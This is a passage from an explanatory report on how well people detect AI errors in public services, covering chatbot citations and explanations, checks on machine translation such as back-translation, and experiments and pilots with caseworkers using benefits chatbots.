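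Removing the explanations would also lead people to accept fewer of the AI's right answers. If people kept behaving as they did in the experiment, sources alone would lead to more correct final answers only if the AI was right less than about 57% of the time. With a more accurate AI, people would get more answers right with both sources and explanations, even though they would also accept more of the AI's wrong answers.

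People agreed with 69.7% of wrong answers whose explanations contradicted themselves, compared with 83.3% of those with consistent explanations. One contradictory explanation stated that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. But the contradictions arose by chance in only three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers, so something else about those three questions may have made people more doubtful. Wrong answers can also be consistent, such as an answer about savings that omits an exemption.

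Most participants (189 of 308) never opened a link, and participants opened at least one in only about a quarter of the replies that had them. When the AI was wrong, people who opened a source answered correctly 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had links but did not open them. Careful people may be more likely to open links, so the links may not have caused all of this difference. People who opened a source still answered incorrectly nearly two-thirds of the time, although the sources were real and generally accurate.

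Sources also made people more confident when the AI was wrong. When wrong answers came without an explanation, people's average confidence was 4.92 out of 7 without sources and 5.43 with them. Some participants wrote that links made an answer more credible. In a smaller study by Kim and colleagues, nine of 16 people using ChatGPT thought its explanations gave a somewhat accurate account of how it had reached its answers. Some of the nine thought so because the replies included sources or numbered steps.

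People can accept a chatbot's wrong answers even when they are free to check them online. Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, gave 199 people six factual questions and a chatbot that was wrong half the time. Participants could consult any other source, and a browser extension recorded the pages they visited. Some always checked the chatbot's answers, while others never did and some wrong answers were accepted. Whether people checked depended mainly on their existing attitudes, such as trust in chatbots, and much less on the answer. People who consulted another AI tool tended to be more accurate, but those who used ordinary web search did not.

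### When checking costs less than doing the task

Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that explanations often fail because of how people weigh effort. People compare the effort of checking an AI's answer with the effort of doing the task themselves and the ease of accepting the answer. On this account, an explanation reduces overreliance if it makes checking easy enough to be worthwhile. The researchers tested this by having people solve mazes with a simulated AI that suggested an exit. On hard mazes, explanations that were easy to check reduced overreliance. People were also less likely to accept wrong suggestions when the rewards for correct answers were larger.

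Kim's results broadly fit this account. A fluent paragraph of facts did little to help people check those facts. A link let them check quickly, and they could notice a contradiction without an outside source. But Kim and colleagues did not measure effort, and most of their participants ignored links they could have opened in a second, so making checking easy is not enough for people who see no need to check.

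Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos argue in *To Trust or to Think* (2021) that people seldom think through each piece of AI advice, and instead develop habits about when to follow it. Better explanations will not help someone who follows the advice out of habit, so the researchers tried designs that interrupted the habit. In one, people had to make their own decision before they saw the AI's suggestion. In others, they had to ask for the suggestion or wait for it.

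These designs reduced overreliance compared with showing advice and an explanation straight away. However, participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most, and people who enjoy demanding thinking benefited more than others. A public service that added such steps might therefore help those people most and drive some others away.

A claimant who has never seen the savings rules can only guess at a first answer, but they know their own circumstances, so a tool could ask about those instead. If it asked where the £18,000 came from before giving an answer, the claimant would mention the compensation without needing to know that it mattered.

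### A statute the claimant cannot interpret

Suppose the claimant does mention the compensation and says they received it ten months ago. The tool replies that the money does not count and links to a regulation, which states that "a relevant payment shall be disregarded for 52 weeks from receipt, save where regulation 9(2) applies".

The claimant can open the link in seconds, but to check the answer they must find out whether their compensation is a "relevant payment", which another regulation defines, and whether regulation 9(2) applies to them. That is nearly all the work of answering the question from scratch. By Vasconcelos and colleagues' account, the citation should do little to prevent overreliance, because it does not make checking the answer easier than doing the task. It could help a benefits adviser who already knows the definitions and only needs to confirm the 52 weeks. High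 stakes may make the claimant try harder than someone solving a maze for a small bonus, but they cannot work out what regulation 9(2) covers through effort alone.

The account also assumes that people can tell whether they have verified an answer. Someone who read the Alaskan provisions that Westlaw AI cited would have seen references to recovering food aid, and might have concluded that the law confirmed the answer. This easy check would then have strengthened a mistaken belief. A citation that people cannot interpret could therefore be worse than none, especially since sources raised confidence in wrong answers in Kim's experiment. These experiments used mazes and trivia questions, not statutes that participants had to interpret, so they cannot show how often this happens.

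A tool could make its answer easier to check by linking to plain-language official guidance as well as the regulation, and by quoting the sentence it relied on. It could also list the facts the answer depends on, such as the source of the money and the date of payment. The claimant could compare those facts with a bank statement without understanding the regulation, just as they could question the £0 in the rule path. They would also learn that the answer will change in two months, when the 52 weeks run out. But if the tool had overlooked regulation 9(2), the list would not include it, and the claimant would need someone who knew the rules to notice the omission.

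## How can people check a translation they cannot read?

A claimant who cannot interpret a regulation can at least see that it is difficult, but someone who reads only one of the two languages cannot see that a fluent translation is wrong. Developers have therefore built tools that give that person something else to check. In experiments, some of these tools helped people who could read the original decide whether a translation was safe to use. The tools help much less when someone can read only the translation. Rules for American courts and hospitals still rely mainly on human translators.

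### Errors that nobody noticed in time

A US court refused asylum to a Pashto-speaking woman from Afghanistan because her written application did not match her interviews. She had told interviewers that she went through one event alone, but the application seemed to mention other people. According to Rest of World's *AI translation is jeopardizing Afghan asylum claims* (2023), Uma Mirkhail, a translator who reviewed the documents, found that an automated tool had changed "I" to "we". The error was hard to notice because a sentence reads as naturally with "we" as with "I".

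Context, a news site run by the Thomson Reuters Foundation, reported in 2023 on a Brazilian asylum seeker it called Carlos, who cannot read or write. In immigration detention in California, he completed his asylum papers by speaking into a tablet with a translation app. The form that reached the court gave the wrong city and state, and some of its sentences were reversed. Samara Zuza, a translator who later worked with him, thinks his first attempts to get released were rejected because of these mistakes.

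Mirkhail and Zuza both work with Respond Crisis Translation, a group that supplies human translators, and their cases cannot show how common such errors are. Both articles also include a 40% figure from the group, but it means something different in each. In Context, one of the group's translators estimates that machine translation caused problems in 40% of the Afghan cases he had worked on. In Rest of World, a translator from the group predicts that at least 40% of asylum decisions would be wrong if people relied on machines. Neither figure is an error rate, because the first is one person's estimate from his own cases and the second is a forecast.

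Errors also occur in live conversations, where they are harder to trace. The Stanford Legal Design Lab's *AI, Machine Translation, and Access to Justice* summarises Cristina Llop's review of machine-translated exchanges between legal services staff and the people they were helping. Programs translated "trial" as "test", "warrant" as "court order", and "due date" as the date a baby is due. The Spanish phrase "me maltrata" can mean "he mistreats me" or "she mistreats me", but the program wrote "he". In some conversations, both sides believed they had understood each other, but the staff were missing key facts.

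*Machine Translation* (Spulak, 2025), a guide from the National Center for State Courts (NCSC), describes a court's pilot system that regularly translated "court" as a place to play sport. This confused the public, and the court's staff could not see what was wrong because they did not speak the language it was translating into.

### One missing word, checked four ways

Suppose a benefits office writes to a Spanish-speaking claimant, "You do not have to repay this money while we decide your appeal." The correct translation begins "No tiene que devolver este dinero". A translation program leaves out "No" and writes "Tiene que devolver este dinero", which tells the claimant to repay. The Spanish is grammatical, and the officer sending the letter reads only English, so can't spot the error by reading it.

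The simplest check is back-translation, in which a program translates the Spanish back into English. The officer would see "You have to repay this money while we decide your appeal." Anyone who compared this carefully with the original would notice that "not" was missing.

Quality estimation automatically predicts how good a translation is without comparing it with a correct version. Developers train a model on translations that people have already rated, and the model then scores new ones. The officer might see a label such as "keeps most of the original meaning". That label would fairly describe most of the words in this sentence, but the claimant would still lose money. A single label also doesn't show the officer which part to question.

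Error highlighting marks the words in the translation that a model classifies as wrong, often using colour to show how serious each error is. It works poorly for this mistake because a missing word leaves nothing to highlight. The model might colour "Tiene que" instead, but the officer does not know that this means "you have to".

The fourth check compares answers to questions. Ki, Duh and Carpuat (2025), in *ASKQE*, describe a system that starts by listing the facts in the English sentence and discarding any that the sentence does not support. A language model writes questions about the remaining facts. A translation program then turns the Spanish back into English, and the language model answers each question twice, once from the original and once from the back-translation. The officer could see something like this:

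| Question | Answer from the original | Answer from the translation |
|---|---|---|
| **Does the claimant have to repay the money during the appeal?** | No | Yes |
| **What is the office deciding?** | The appeal | The appeal |

In a long letter, this would direct the officer to the fact that had changed, provided one of the model's questions covered it. But different answers do not always mean a bad translation. Ki and colleagues simulated decisions to accept or reject medical translations and compared them with professional translators' ratings. When very few mismatched answers were enough to reject a translation, the decision was right only 42% of the time, so many mismatches must have been harmless.

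The system's best score was 76%, higher than any rival measure but only slightly above the 74% scored by a rule that tolerated about five mismatches. That rule probably accepted nearly every translation, because the system averaged only 3.4 questions per passage.

### What a back-translation can hide

Back-translation involves two translations, and either can go wrong. The second can introduce an error, so the officer may reject a translation that was fine. It can also undo an error in the first, so the officer may send a translation that is wrong.

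If the office writes "Go to the court on 5 May" and the program makes the mistake that NCSC staff observed, the Spanish could be "Vaya a la cancha el 5 de mayo", which sends the claimant to a sports court. Because "cancha" also translates into English as "court", the back-translation could match the original word for word. The question-and-answer table wouldn't reveal the mistake either, because the answer to where the claimant should go would be "the court" both times.

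A dropped negation could go unnoticed in a similar way. If the officer asks a chatbot to translate the letter and then translate it back in the same conversation, the chatbot can still draw on the original English. It might copy the original sentence, including the "not", instead of translating the Spanish. Using a different program to translate the letter back would reduce this risk, but it would not help with "cancha".

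In *ASKQE*, Ki and colleagues assume that a good translation program is unlikely to hide errors when it translates a text back into the original language, and will at worst add some, which would make users too cautious. This assumption seems reasonable for a missing "not" if the program translates the Spanish afresh. It is doubtful for English words with both an everyday and a legal meaning, such as "sentence" and "charge", which are common in official letters.

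### What happened when people used the checks

*Physician Detection of Clinical Harm in Machine Translation* (Mehandru, Agrawal and colleagues, 2023) tested quality estimation and back-translation on 65 physicians who knew no Chinese. The physicians read 28 sentences from real instructions for patients leaving an emergency department, along with Chinese translations from Google Translate, and decided whether to give each translation to a patient who read only Chinese. They first decided without help. Then 30 of them saw a quality label for each translation, and the other 35 saw a back-translation. Three bilingual physicians had judged 15 of the translations adequate and 13 inadequate.

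The researchers weighted each decision by the physician's confidence, so a confident mistake lowered the score more than a hesitant one. With quality estimation, the average score rose significantly, from 11.2 to 19.6. With back-translation, it rose only slightly, from 7.9 to 8.6. But the physicians with back-translations were much better at rejecting dangerous translations, as these examples show.

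| Content of the mistranslated instruction | Risk to the patient | Rejected with quality estimation | Rejected with back-translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Epilepsy diagnosis and three drugs** | Life-threatening | 80% | 97% |
| **Doses of two antibiotics** | High | 53% | 94% |
| **Surgeons drained the knee** | High | 37% | 91% |
| **Drink fluids today** | Moderate | 40% | 89% |
| **Avoid ibuprofen, naproxen and aspirin** | Mild | 23% | 31% |

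The system gave its best quality label to two of the nine translations that posed at least a moderate risk, and its middle label to five. Physicians who trusted the labels would have accepted some of these translations. However, physicians using quality estimation were more likely than those using back-translation to judge adequate translations correctly and with confidence. Back-translations may have made physicians distrust some good translations, because translating back into English can introduce awkward wording.

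Which tool is better therefore depends partly on how often the program fails. The researchers chose difficult sentences, and nearly half of the translations were inadequate. In an earlier study they cite, 8% of the sentences Google translated into Chinese and 2% of those it translated into Spanish risked significant harm to patients. At those rates, a tool that makes people suspicious of good translations would cause many needless delays. An office might still accept the delays for a letter about repayment, where reversing the meaning of one sentence could cost the claimant hundreds of pounds.

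Ki, Duh and Carpuat (2025), in *Should I Share this Translation?*, compared four aids for judging translations. They asked 73 English speakers with little or no Spanish to judge 20 Spanish translations of COVID-19 guidance, half of which were safe to use. Participants decided whether to share each translation with a Spanish-speaking neighbour or have a bilingual person review it first. They decided first without help, then again with one of the aids.

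| Aid | Final decision correct | Changed a right decision to a wrong one | Kept a wrong decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Error highlights** | 64.7% | 10.0% | 25.6% |
| **Language model's written assessment** | 69.3% | 13.3% | 18.1% |
| **Back-translation** | 71.6% | 7.2% | 21.1% |
| **Question-and-answer table** | 76.5% | 7.8% | 15.3% |

Every aid significantly improved people's decisions, except for error highlights. The question-and-answer tables scored highest, but not significantly higher than back-translation, and with about 18 people per group the experiment could easily have missed a real difference. Compared with people's unaided decisions, accuracy improved slightly more with back-translation (18.7%) than with the tables (16.1%). An office could therefore start with back-translation, which is free and needs no special software.

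The written assessments are a reason to be cautious about asking a chatbot whether a translation is right. People found these assessments as helpful as back-translations, but abandoned correct decisions because of them more often than with any other aid. With the other three aids, people were significantly better at recognising good translations than bad ones.

Back-translation improved overall decisions in the COVID-19 experiment but not in the one with physicians, perhaps because the errors were different. Google Translate had made the physicians' Chinese translations and also translated them back, so it could have undone its own mistakes. The COVID-19 errors came from a set that researchers had created by having another model alter correct translations. Google Translate only translated the altered text back, which would tend to expose the change. If this explains the different results,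 the physicians' results are a better guide to everyday use. Neither experiment used legal text.

Back-translation can also reassure people without good reason. Mehandru and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which people tried to book a hotel room in a language they did not speak. Seeing back-translations made them much more confident in the translations but did not improve the translations themselves.

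### When someone sees only the translation

Like the benefits officer, the participants in these experiments could read the original. Translating the Spanish letter back into English would not help the claimant who receives it, because they cannot read English. Ki and colleagues accept that back-translation would not suit such readers and that question-and-answer tables would need a new design, which they have not yet tested.

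Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Machine Translation Literacy*, showed 452 visitors to a language museum in Washington, D.C. four short Spanish messages from a fictional woman retracing her steps to find a lost item. Each message came with an English translation, and visitors chose which of two pictures the message described. Two of the four translations contained an error. In one message, the woman said she had stepped on letters and signs in many languages, referring to a patch of floor near a lift. The translation began "Write letters and signs", which seemed to describe a wall of sticky notes.

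Visitors with good Spanish noticed every kind of error. Those with some Spanish noticed clumsy English but missed changes in meaning. The 63 visitors with no Spanish did not reliably notice even the clumsy English, although native English speakers had spotted it when the researchers tested the messages beforehand. When an error pointed to the wrong picture, people with little or no Spanish chose it more often, and their confidence did not drop noticeably.

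Xiao and colleagues conclude that these visitors mostly relied on bad translations because they did not know what else to do. After losing points because of errors, visitors more often tried comparing the English with the Spanish, but this did not work for those who knew little Spanish. People might try harder with an eviction notice than with a lost item in a museum, but they still could not read the original.

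The Afghan woman was better placed than the judge to catch the error in her case, because she knew what she had said. The judge could only compare the statement with the interviews, and that comparison counted against the woman. If someone had translated the English statement back into Pashto and read it to her before she submitted it, she might have noticed the "we". A back-translation read aloud would also have suited Carlos, who could not have used a written one.

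In a live conversation, an adviser can ask the other person to explain what they understood. Physicians call this teach-back and use it with patients who speak another language. The adviser might ask, "What will you do about the money while you wait?" If the claimant replies that they will pay it back this week, the adviser knows something has gone wrong, even if the same program translates the reply. Llop also recommends that English-speaking staff use short sentences, avoid vague pronouns and confirm the meaning as they go.

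### Correction by a professional translator

Post-editing, in which a human translator corrects a machine translation, avoids the weaknesses of these checks because the translator reads both languages. In one test, 27 professional translators produced Spanish versions of English government legal documents, some from scratch and some by post-editing, and evaluated translation quality. Post-editing was significantly faster, and the overall quality was similar. GPT-4's uncorrected translations scored higher than those from DeepL and Google Translate. Machines translate Spanish better than most languages, though, and a translator working from a poorer draft would have more to correct.

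The Superior Court of Orange County, California, has built its translation service around post-editing. Its Court Application for Translation (CAT), described in NCSC's *Navigating AI in court translation*, is a customised version of Microsoft's Azure translator. Certified translators and interpreters check the quality of CAT's translations. The court records errors to improve the system and adds a disclaimer to translated documents. It introduced the service in phases, starting with Spanish and Vietnamese, the two languages its users need most.

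NCSC says the system has made translation cheaper and faster, but it gives no figures for either, or for how many errors reach the public. The court could use its error records to improve the system. For example, if reviewers kept correcting the same legal term, the court could fix that term in the system and test whether the errors stopped.

Such fixes can introduce new errors. One legal service used a glossary that made its program translate "address" as a mailing address, even when a clerk asked, "What issue do you want to address?" Llop's team retrained a system on more than 8,000 passages that experts had translated. The results improved, but the system overused legal language, writing "petition" where the right word was "form". Reviewers therefore still have to read every sentence, even though a customised system may make fewer errors overall.

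Reviewers can miss errors too, especially in text that reads smoothly. Becker's Hospital Review's *What the New U.S. Civil Rights Language Access Report Means for Healthcare* advises a second check of translated materials, with proofreading by another translator as one option. That would give more protection for a consent form or a court order but require twice as many people with the right skills.

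### What the rules require

Spulak advises courts never to use machine translation in hearings, and never to use it without professional review for court forms or legal information. Staff may use it for brief exchanges, such as telling someone where the toilet is. Even a question about where to file papers is risky, because a wrong answer could have legal consequences. Courts should use a notice prepared by a professional translator to tell people when a text was machine translated and that they can ask for a human. They should also get informed consent before using machine translation in person, and provide a way to complain. Courts should keep a record of the program's input and output so that complaints are workable.

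The guide is only advice, but state courts that receive federal money must comply with Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, which prohibits discrimination based on national origin, including discrimination against people with limited English. Spulak cites Justice Department guidance from 2011 that strongly discouraged unreviewed machine translation "even if a disclaimer is added", and warns that federal guidance was changing quickly. The department issued new guidance in 2025. The National Immigration Law Center, an immigrants' rights group, argues in *Trump Administration’s Attempts to Dismantle Language Access Do Not Erase Civil Rights* (2025) that the underlying law still applies.

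Health care has a more specific rule, made under the Affordable Care Act. A qualified human translator must review a machine translation if the text is critical to a person's rights, benefits or access to care, if accuracy is essential, or if the original contains complex, technical or non-literal language. The government's online edition of the regulation, eCFR's *Meaningful access for individuals with limited English proficiency*, shows that this wording was in force on 20 July 2026. If a hospital covered by the rule used machine translation for the letter about repayment, a translator would have to review it before the hospital sent it. The EU's AI Act, by contrast, generally exempts translation as a preparatory task.

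*AI In Healthcare Translation And Interpretive Services* (Nguyen, 2026) describes a December 2024 letter in which the US health department allowed one narrow exception. Providers can use an unreviewed translation in an emergency if a translator checks it "as soon as practicable", and patients should be warned about possible errors. Earlier that year, the department had declined to require human review of every machine translation, or to require providers to tell patients when they used one.

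A 2026 rule from the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) removes disparate impact as a basis for finding discrimination under Title VI, as KFF's *HHS's Elimination of Disparate Impact to Determine Discrimination* (2026) explains. Disparate impact means that a practice harms one group more than others, even if nobody intended it to. A complaint that an organisation's poor translations disadvantage Spanish speakers may now be harder to win under Title VI. The duty to have a translator review important texts may survive the change, because its wording does not require proof of disparate impact.

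States differ on whether a disclaimer can replace human review. California's AB 3030 requires a disclaimer on AI communications in health care that no human has reviewed, but it does not require review. Another California bill, AB 1242, which was before the state Senate in May 2026, would exclude unreviewed AI output from the legal definition of a translation in health care.

Professional bodies favour human review. The American Translators Association, which Spulak quotes, considers free tools useful for getting the gist of a text, but says that even custom-built systems need human review. *AUSIT Position Statement on the use of machine translation* (Hlavac, 2025), written for a national association of translators and interpreters in Australia, says that agencies must tell clients when they use AI, so that clients can choose a human instead. It says that agencies should also tell any translator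 they ask to correct the AI's output. These bodies represent people whose work machine translation could replace, but the NCSC, which has no such interest, gives courts much the same advice.

### When no translator is available

Where professional reviewers are available, there is a strong case for having them check every important translation, because readers usually cannot detect errors and the other available checks miss some. Correcting a machine translation also takes less time than translating from scratch. A benefits office that sends thousands of letters from a few Spanish templates could have a translator review each template once, with little delay.

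The case for insisting on review is harder to make for a letter about one person's circumstances in a language with few translators. Tarjimly, a non-profit that connects refugees with volunteer translators, received four times as many requests for Afghan languages in 2022 as in 2021. According to Respond Crisis Translation's *Lost in AI mistranslation*, a lack of funding forces asylum seekers to use machine translation on the hundreds of documents in their applications. If an office insists on review but has no reviewer, the claimant may get the letter in English and paste it into a free app. The claimant would then rely on an unreviewed translation anyway, and the office would not know what that translation said.

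Machine translation also tends to be worst in the languages with the fewest translators. Spulak cites a 2021 study in which Google Translate's versions of hospital discharge instructions were 94% accurate in Spanish, 82% in Chinese, 68% in Farsi and 55% in Armenian. Newer systems are probably better, but some languages still have far less text to train them on. Hlavac reports that AI tools do not yet work well for most of the more than 350 languages used in Australia.

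The checks may also be less useful for rarer languages. The experiments covered only Chinese and Spanish. A program that translates poorly into Armenian may also translate poorly out of it, and an officer who saw errors in every back-translation could not tell which letters had been mistranslated. Quality estimation depends on translations that people have rated, and these are likely to be scarce for rarer languages.

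*AI Translations in Community Advocacy*, guidance from the Asian American civil rights group Advancing Justice – AAJC, calls an AI draft with human review "a good compromise" for organisations that cannot afford full human translation. It does not endorse AI translation without human oversight. One of its examples is a sign meant to warn people not to fall on a stone path, which instead tells them to "fall down carefully". The reviewer must know both the language and the culture, so this approach saves money but still depends on people who are in short supply.

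In the meantime, an office could adapt the health department's emergency exception. It could send a machine translation immediately, mark it as unreviewed, give a phone number for an interpreter, and follow up with a corrected version. This would work for the repayment letter if the office took no action against the claimant until the corrected version arrived.

It would work less well for an asylum statement, because a judge may compare the first version with everything the applicant says later. The applicant is usually better off waiting for a translator. If a deadline is about to pass, they could submit the statement in their own language along with the machine translation, so that a translator can later show which words were theirs.

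## Do advisers catch a chatbot's mistakes?

Advisers know the system and can look up a rule before passing it on, but they can still miss a chatbot's mistakes. When researchers tested benefits caseworkers, the caseworkers accepted many wrong answers, even on questions that most of their colleagues could answer alone. They still did better with a chatbot than without one, because it was usually right more often than they were. Charities that have introduced similar tools report good results, but they have mostly measured speed, satisfaction and how often staff approve the drafts, which don't show how many mistakes get through.

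### An experiment with 125 caseworkers

Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs in social services*, tested advice about the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), which helps low-income Americans buy food. They recruited 125 caseworkers from non-profit organisations in California, with an average of about four years' experience. These caseworkers help people apply for benefits but do not decide claims. They deal with so many programmes that they seldom become experts in any one.

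Each caseworker answered 45 multiple-choice questions about California's version of SNAP. The questions were hard because the researchers based them on mistakes that government staff often make. Two specialists confirmed each answer. One question was whether a client could deduct the cost of travelling to a medical appointment. The answer was yes for an older client on Social Security, but no for a client under 60 without a disability.

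A control group of 31 saw only the questions. The other 94 also saw a suggestion with each question, displayed gradually as if a chatbot were typing it. GPT-4o and a smaller version of it had written the suggestions in advance. For each question, SNAP experts and the researchers picked the most helpful right suggestion and, where the models had made a usable mistake, the most plausible wrong one. This let the researchers set how often each person's "chatbot" was right, from 53% to 100%. The results therefore apply to tools of a given accuracy, whichever model they use, although a newer model's mistakes might be harder to spot.

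| Suggestions shown | Caseworkers | Average accuracy of suggestions | Average accuracy of caseworkers |
|---|---|---|---|
| **None** | 31 | – | 49.0% |
| **53–73% right** | 26 | 63% | 57.1% |
| **80–93% right** | 17 | 87% | 73.2% |
| **96–100% right** | 51 | 98% | 76.3% |

Even the least accurate chatbots raised caseworkers' scores by 8 percentage points, and the best raised them by 27. In all three groups, though, caseworkers scored lower on average than the chatbot they were using. They typically spent a little under 40 seconds on a question with or without the chatbot's suggestions.

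### Right answers that caseworkers rejected

Gosciak and colleagues call this shortfall the "AI underreliance plateau". Caseworkers' accuracy rose with the chatbot's, but began to fall behind it once the chatbot was about 80% accurate. The gap was wide above 90%, and widest on the hardest questions. When every suggestion was right, caseworkers answered 65% of hard questions correctly, far more than the control group's 22%, but they still rejected the right answer about a third of the time.

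The shortfall is clear, but it is less certain that caseworkers' accuracy levels off. Between the middle group and the top group, the chatbots' average accuracy rose by 11 points and the caseworkers' by 3. The middle group had only 17 people, so caseworkers' accuracy could have levelled off or kept rising at its earlier rate.

Caseworkers could not tell how good their chatbot was, which is a more specific problem than the lack of trust the researchers blame. At the end, they estimated what share of its suggestions had been right, and their estimates had almost no relationship to the true share (a correlation of 0.04). They also followed suggestions at about the same rate whether the chatbot was good or bad. People who had accepted more of the earlier suggestions were more likely to accept the next one, which fits the argument by Buçinca and colleagues that people develop habits about when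 to follow AI.

If a chatbot is more accurate than an adviser who cannot tell its right suggestions from its wrong ones, the adviser will score best by accepting all of them. Caseworkers who believed their chatbot was more accurate did score higher, even after the researchers adjusted for its actual accuracy. But an adviser who accepts every suggestion catches none of the chatbot's mistakes, so they all reach clients.

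Because chatbots may improve a lot, Gosciak and colleagues consider rejected right answers a much larger problem than accepted wrong ones. Their results support this for very accurate tools. In the group with the most accurate chatbot, caseworkers got about 24 questions in 100 wrong, but the chatbot was wrong on only about two of those 100, so at least 21 of the 24 errors must have come from rejecting a right suggestion. With a less accurate chatbot, accepted mistakes make up a larger share of the errors.

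### How accurate must a chatbot be to help?

A chatbot that is sometimes wrong helps on some questions and does harm on others. Whether it helps on average depends on how accurate caseworkers are when its suggestion is right (a), when its suggestion is wrong (b) and when they work alone (c). If the chatbot is right on a share p of the questions, caseworkers who use it have an average accuracy of:

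p × a + (1 − p) × b

This is higher than c, their accuracy alone, when:

p > (c − b) / (a − b)

The fraction is the drop in accuracy caused by a wrong suggestion, divided by the full difference in accuracy between getting a right suggestion and getting a wrong one.

Gosciak and colleagues measured a, b and c on the 35 questions where some caseworkers saw a wrong suggestion. The last column below shows the formula's result for their figures.

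| Questions | Alone (c) | Right suggestion (a) | Wrong suggestion (b) | Break-even accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **All 35** | 38.0% | 72.9% | 18.5% | 36% |
| **Easy (4)** | 75.0% | 85.4% | 29.7% | 81% |
| **Medium (11)** | 53.9% | 79.1% | 22.2% | 56% |
| **Hard (20)** | 22.4% | 67.7% | 13.2% | 17% |

For all 35 questions, the result is (38.0 − 18.5) / (72.9 − 18.5) = 19.5 / 54.4, or 36%. For the easy questions, it is (75.0 − 29.7) / (85.4 − 29.7) = 45.3 / 55.7, or 81%.

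The denominator hardly varies, because at every level of difficulty caseworkers were about 55 percentage points more accurate with a right suggestion than with a wrong one. The thresholds differ because of what caseworkers already knew. On easy questions, three-quarters of them were right without help, so a right suggestion raised accuracy by only 10 points, while a wrong one lowered it by 45. It therefore takes more than four right suggestions to make up for one wrong one. On hard questions, a right suggestion raised accuracy by 45 points and a wrong one lowered it by only 9, because few caseworkers would have been right without help.

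The thresholds are rough, especially the one for easy questions, which is based on only four questions. The researchers also classed a question as easy if the control group did well on it. Some questions may have qualified partly by luck, which would make the 81% too high and, by the same reasoning, the figure for hard questions too low. The overall figure also depends on the mix of questions. Across the full test, where unaided caseworkers scored 49%, the researchers' regression implies a break-even accuracy of about 48%. This is an extrapolation, because it is slightly below the accuracy of the worst chatbot they tested.

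A chatbot from Nava, an American company that builds technology for public services, inspired the experiment. It got 85% of the multiple-choice questions right, but only 76% when the researchers asked them without answer options, as a caseworker would. Both scores are well above the overall threshold, but 76% is below the threshold for easy questions. The chatbot may still score above that threshold on easy questions, because models make fewer mistakes on them. To find out, an organisation would have to test its tool separately on the routine questions that its staff already answer well.

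The formula also treats all wrong answers as equally harmful. A client wrongly told that they are ineligible may lose the whole benefit, while a mistake about one deduction changes the amount. Gosciak and colleagues suggest that caseworkers should perhaps not use a chatbot for the most consequential questions, such as those about eligibility.

Caseworkers did particularly badly on questions whose answers depend on the client's circumstances. The test included four of these, among them the one about medical travel. Caseworkers got 33% of them right on their own, 68% with a correct suggestion and 7% with an incorrect one. Four questions are too few for a firm conclusion, but such a weakness would matter because advice work consists largely of applying general rules to one person's facts.

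### What the experiment leaves out

The researchers asked participants not to use search engines or other tools, but caseworkers on the job can look up an answer they doubt. The suggestions also came without citations, whereas Nava's real chatbot quotes policy documents and links to them. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, links to sources led people to accept fewer wrong answers, although most people never opened one. Gosciak and colleagues are now studying whether citations make caseworkers more accurate.

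Participants also had less reason to be careful than they would at work, because no client stood to lose anything. More than a third failed a demanding check of whether they were reading the instructions. The researchers kept them in the main results because real caseworkers are often distracted too. The results were similar without them. Many of the questions were also unfamiliar, as caseworkers said that, on average, about half resembled situations that came up with their clients.

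These conditions probably made it harder to catch mistakes than it is at work, but other conditions made the chatbot look more useful. Nobody had to describe a client's situation to the chatbot and get a relevant reply, and the correct suggestions were the best that the models had produced. The answer options also narrowed the choice, while a real client's question may have an answer that neither the caseworker nor the chatbot has thought of.

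The experiment may exaggerate the harm, especially on easy questions, because caseworkers saw a suggestion every time, whereas in practice they choose when to ask. Nava PBC found that some people skipped its chatbot when they felt they already knew the answer. If advisers ask only when they are unsure, wrong suggestions will replace right answers less often. This depends on advisers recognizing when they might be wrong, and the control group still got a quarter of the easy questions wrong.

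### Nava's pilot in Los Angeles

Nava also tried its chatbot in real work, in a 14-week pilot with 61 caseworkers at six organisations in Los Angeles County (Chen, Esposito and colleagues, *Evaluating a GenAI-powered assistive chatbot for caseworkers*). The chatbot answered from documents its developers had approved, and they designed it to flag questions outside its scope.

About 65% of the caseworkers with access to the chatbot used it. They sent an average of 14 prompts each, or one a week, and use declined over time. Forty per cent of those who answered a survey said they would recommend it to colleagues. The evaluators could not tell whether it made the work less stressful or easier to learn, because the pilot was small and too few people completed the final survey.

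Some caseworkers needed the tool so rarely that they forgot about it. Others wanted details of local shelters and hotlines, which it lacked. Some feared passing on outdated rules and asked for a "last updated" date on every answer. A date would help them decide whether to check an answer, but it could not show that the answer was correct on that date.

The report's main finding is that the chatbot improved caseworkers' accuracy by an average of 40%. This figure appears to come from the experiment with 125 caseworkers, where accuracy rose by 21 percentage points from 49%, and not from the pilot. The pilot's results cover use, satisfaction and workload, not how many wrong answers caseworkers caught. In the experiment, the researchers chose how accurate the suggestions were, so the average gain partly reflects their choices. But the group whose suggestions came closest to the real chatbot's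 accuracy gained 24 points, so those choices don't seem to have inflated the result. Two of the report's six authors work for Nava, and the others are university researchers.

### Caddy and the supervisor's check

Citizens Advice, a network of charities in England and Wales that gives free advice on matters such as benefits, debt and housing, puts a second person between the chatbot and the client. Its local charity for Stockport, Oldham, Rochdale and Trafford built a tool called Caddy and developed it further with the Incubator for Artificial Intelligence (i.AI), a UK government team. Stanford Justice Innovation's *How AI is Augmenting Human-Led Legal Advice at Citizens Advice* explains that trainees used to take difficult questions to a supervisor, but there were too few supervisors to answer them all promptly.

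Suppose a client phones to ask whether compensation for a criminal injury counts towards the savings limit for a benefit. The adviser types the question into the office's chat software. Caddy searches the government website GOV.UK and Citizens Advice's guidance, then drafts an answer with links. A supervisor reads the draft, adds any corrections or context, and approves or rejects it. According to the tool's documentation, *Introducing Caddy*, the adviser sees the answer only if the supervisor approves it, and otherwise sees the supervisor's comments. The adviser then explains an approved answer to the client.

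The supervisor's approval also has a legal purpose. In *Building Caddy*, published by SCVO, a Scottish association of voluntary organisations, Stuart Pearson of Citizens Advice says that immigration advice requires accreditation. Caddy complies because a supervisor at an accredited organisation validates each answer. Asked whether the money would be better spent on training, Pearson called the supervisor's role "a crucial safeguard" against AI errors.

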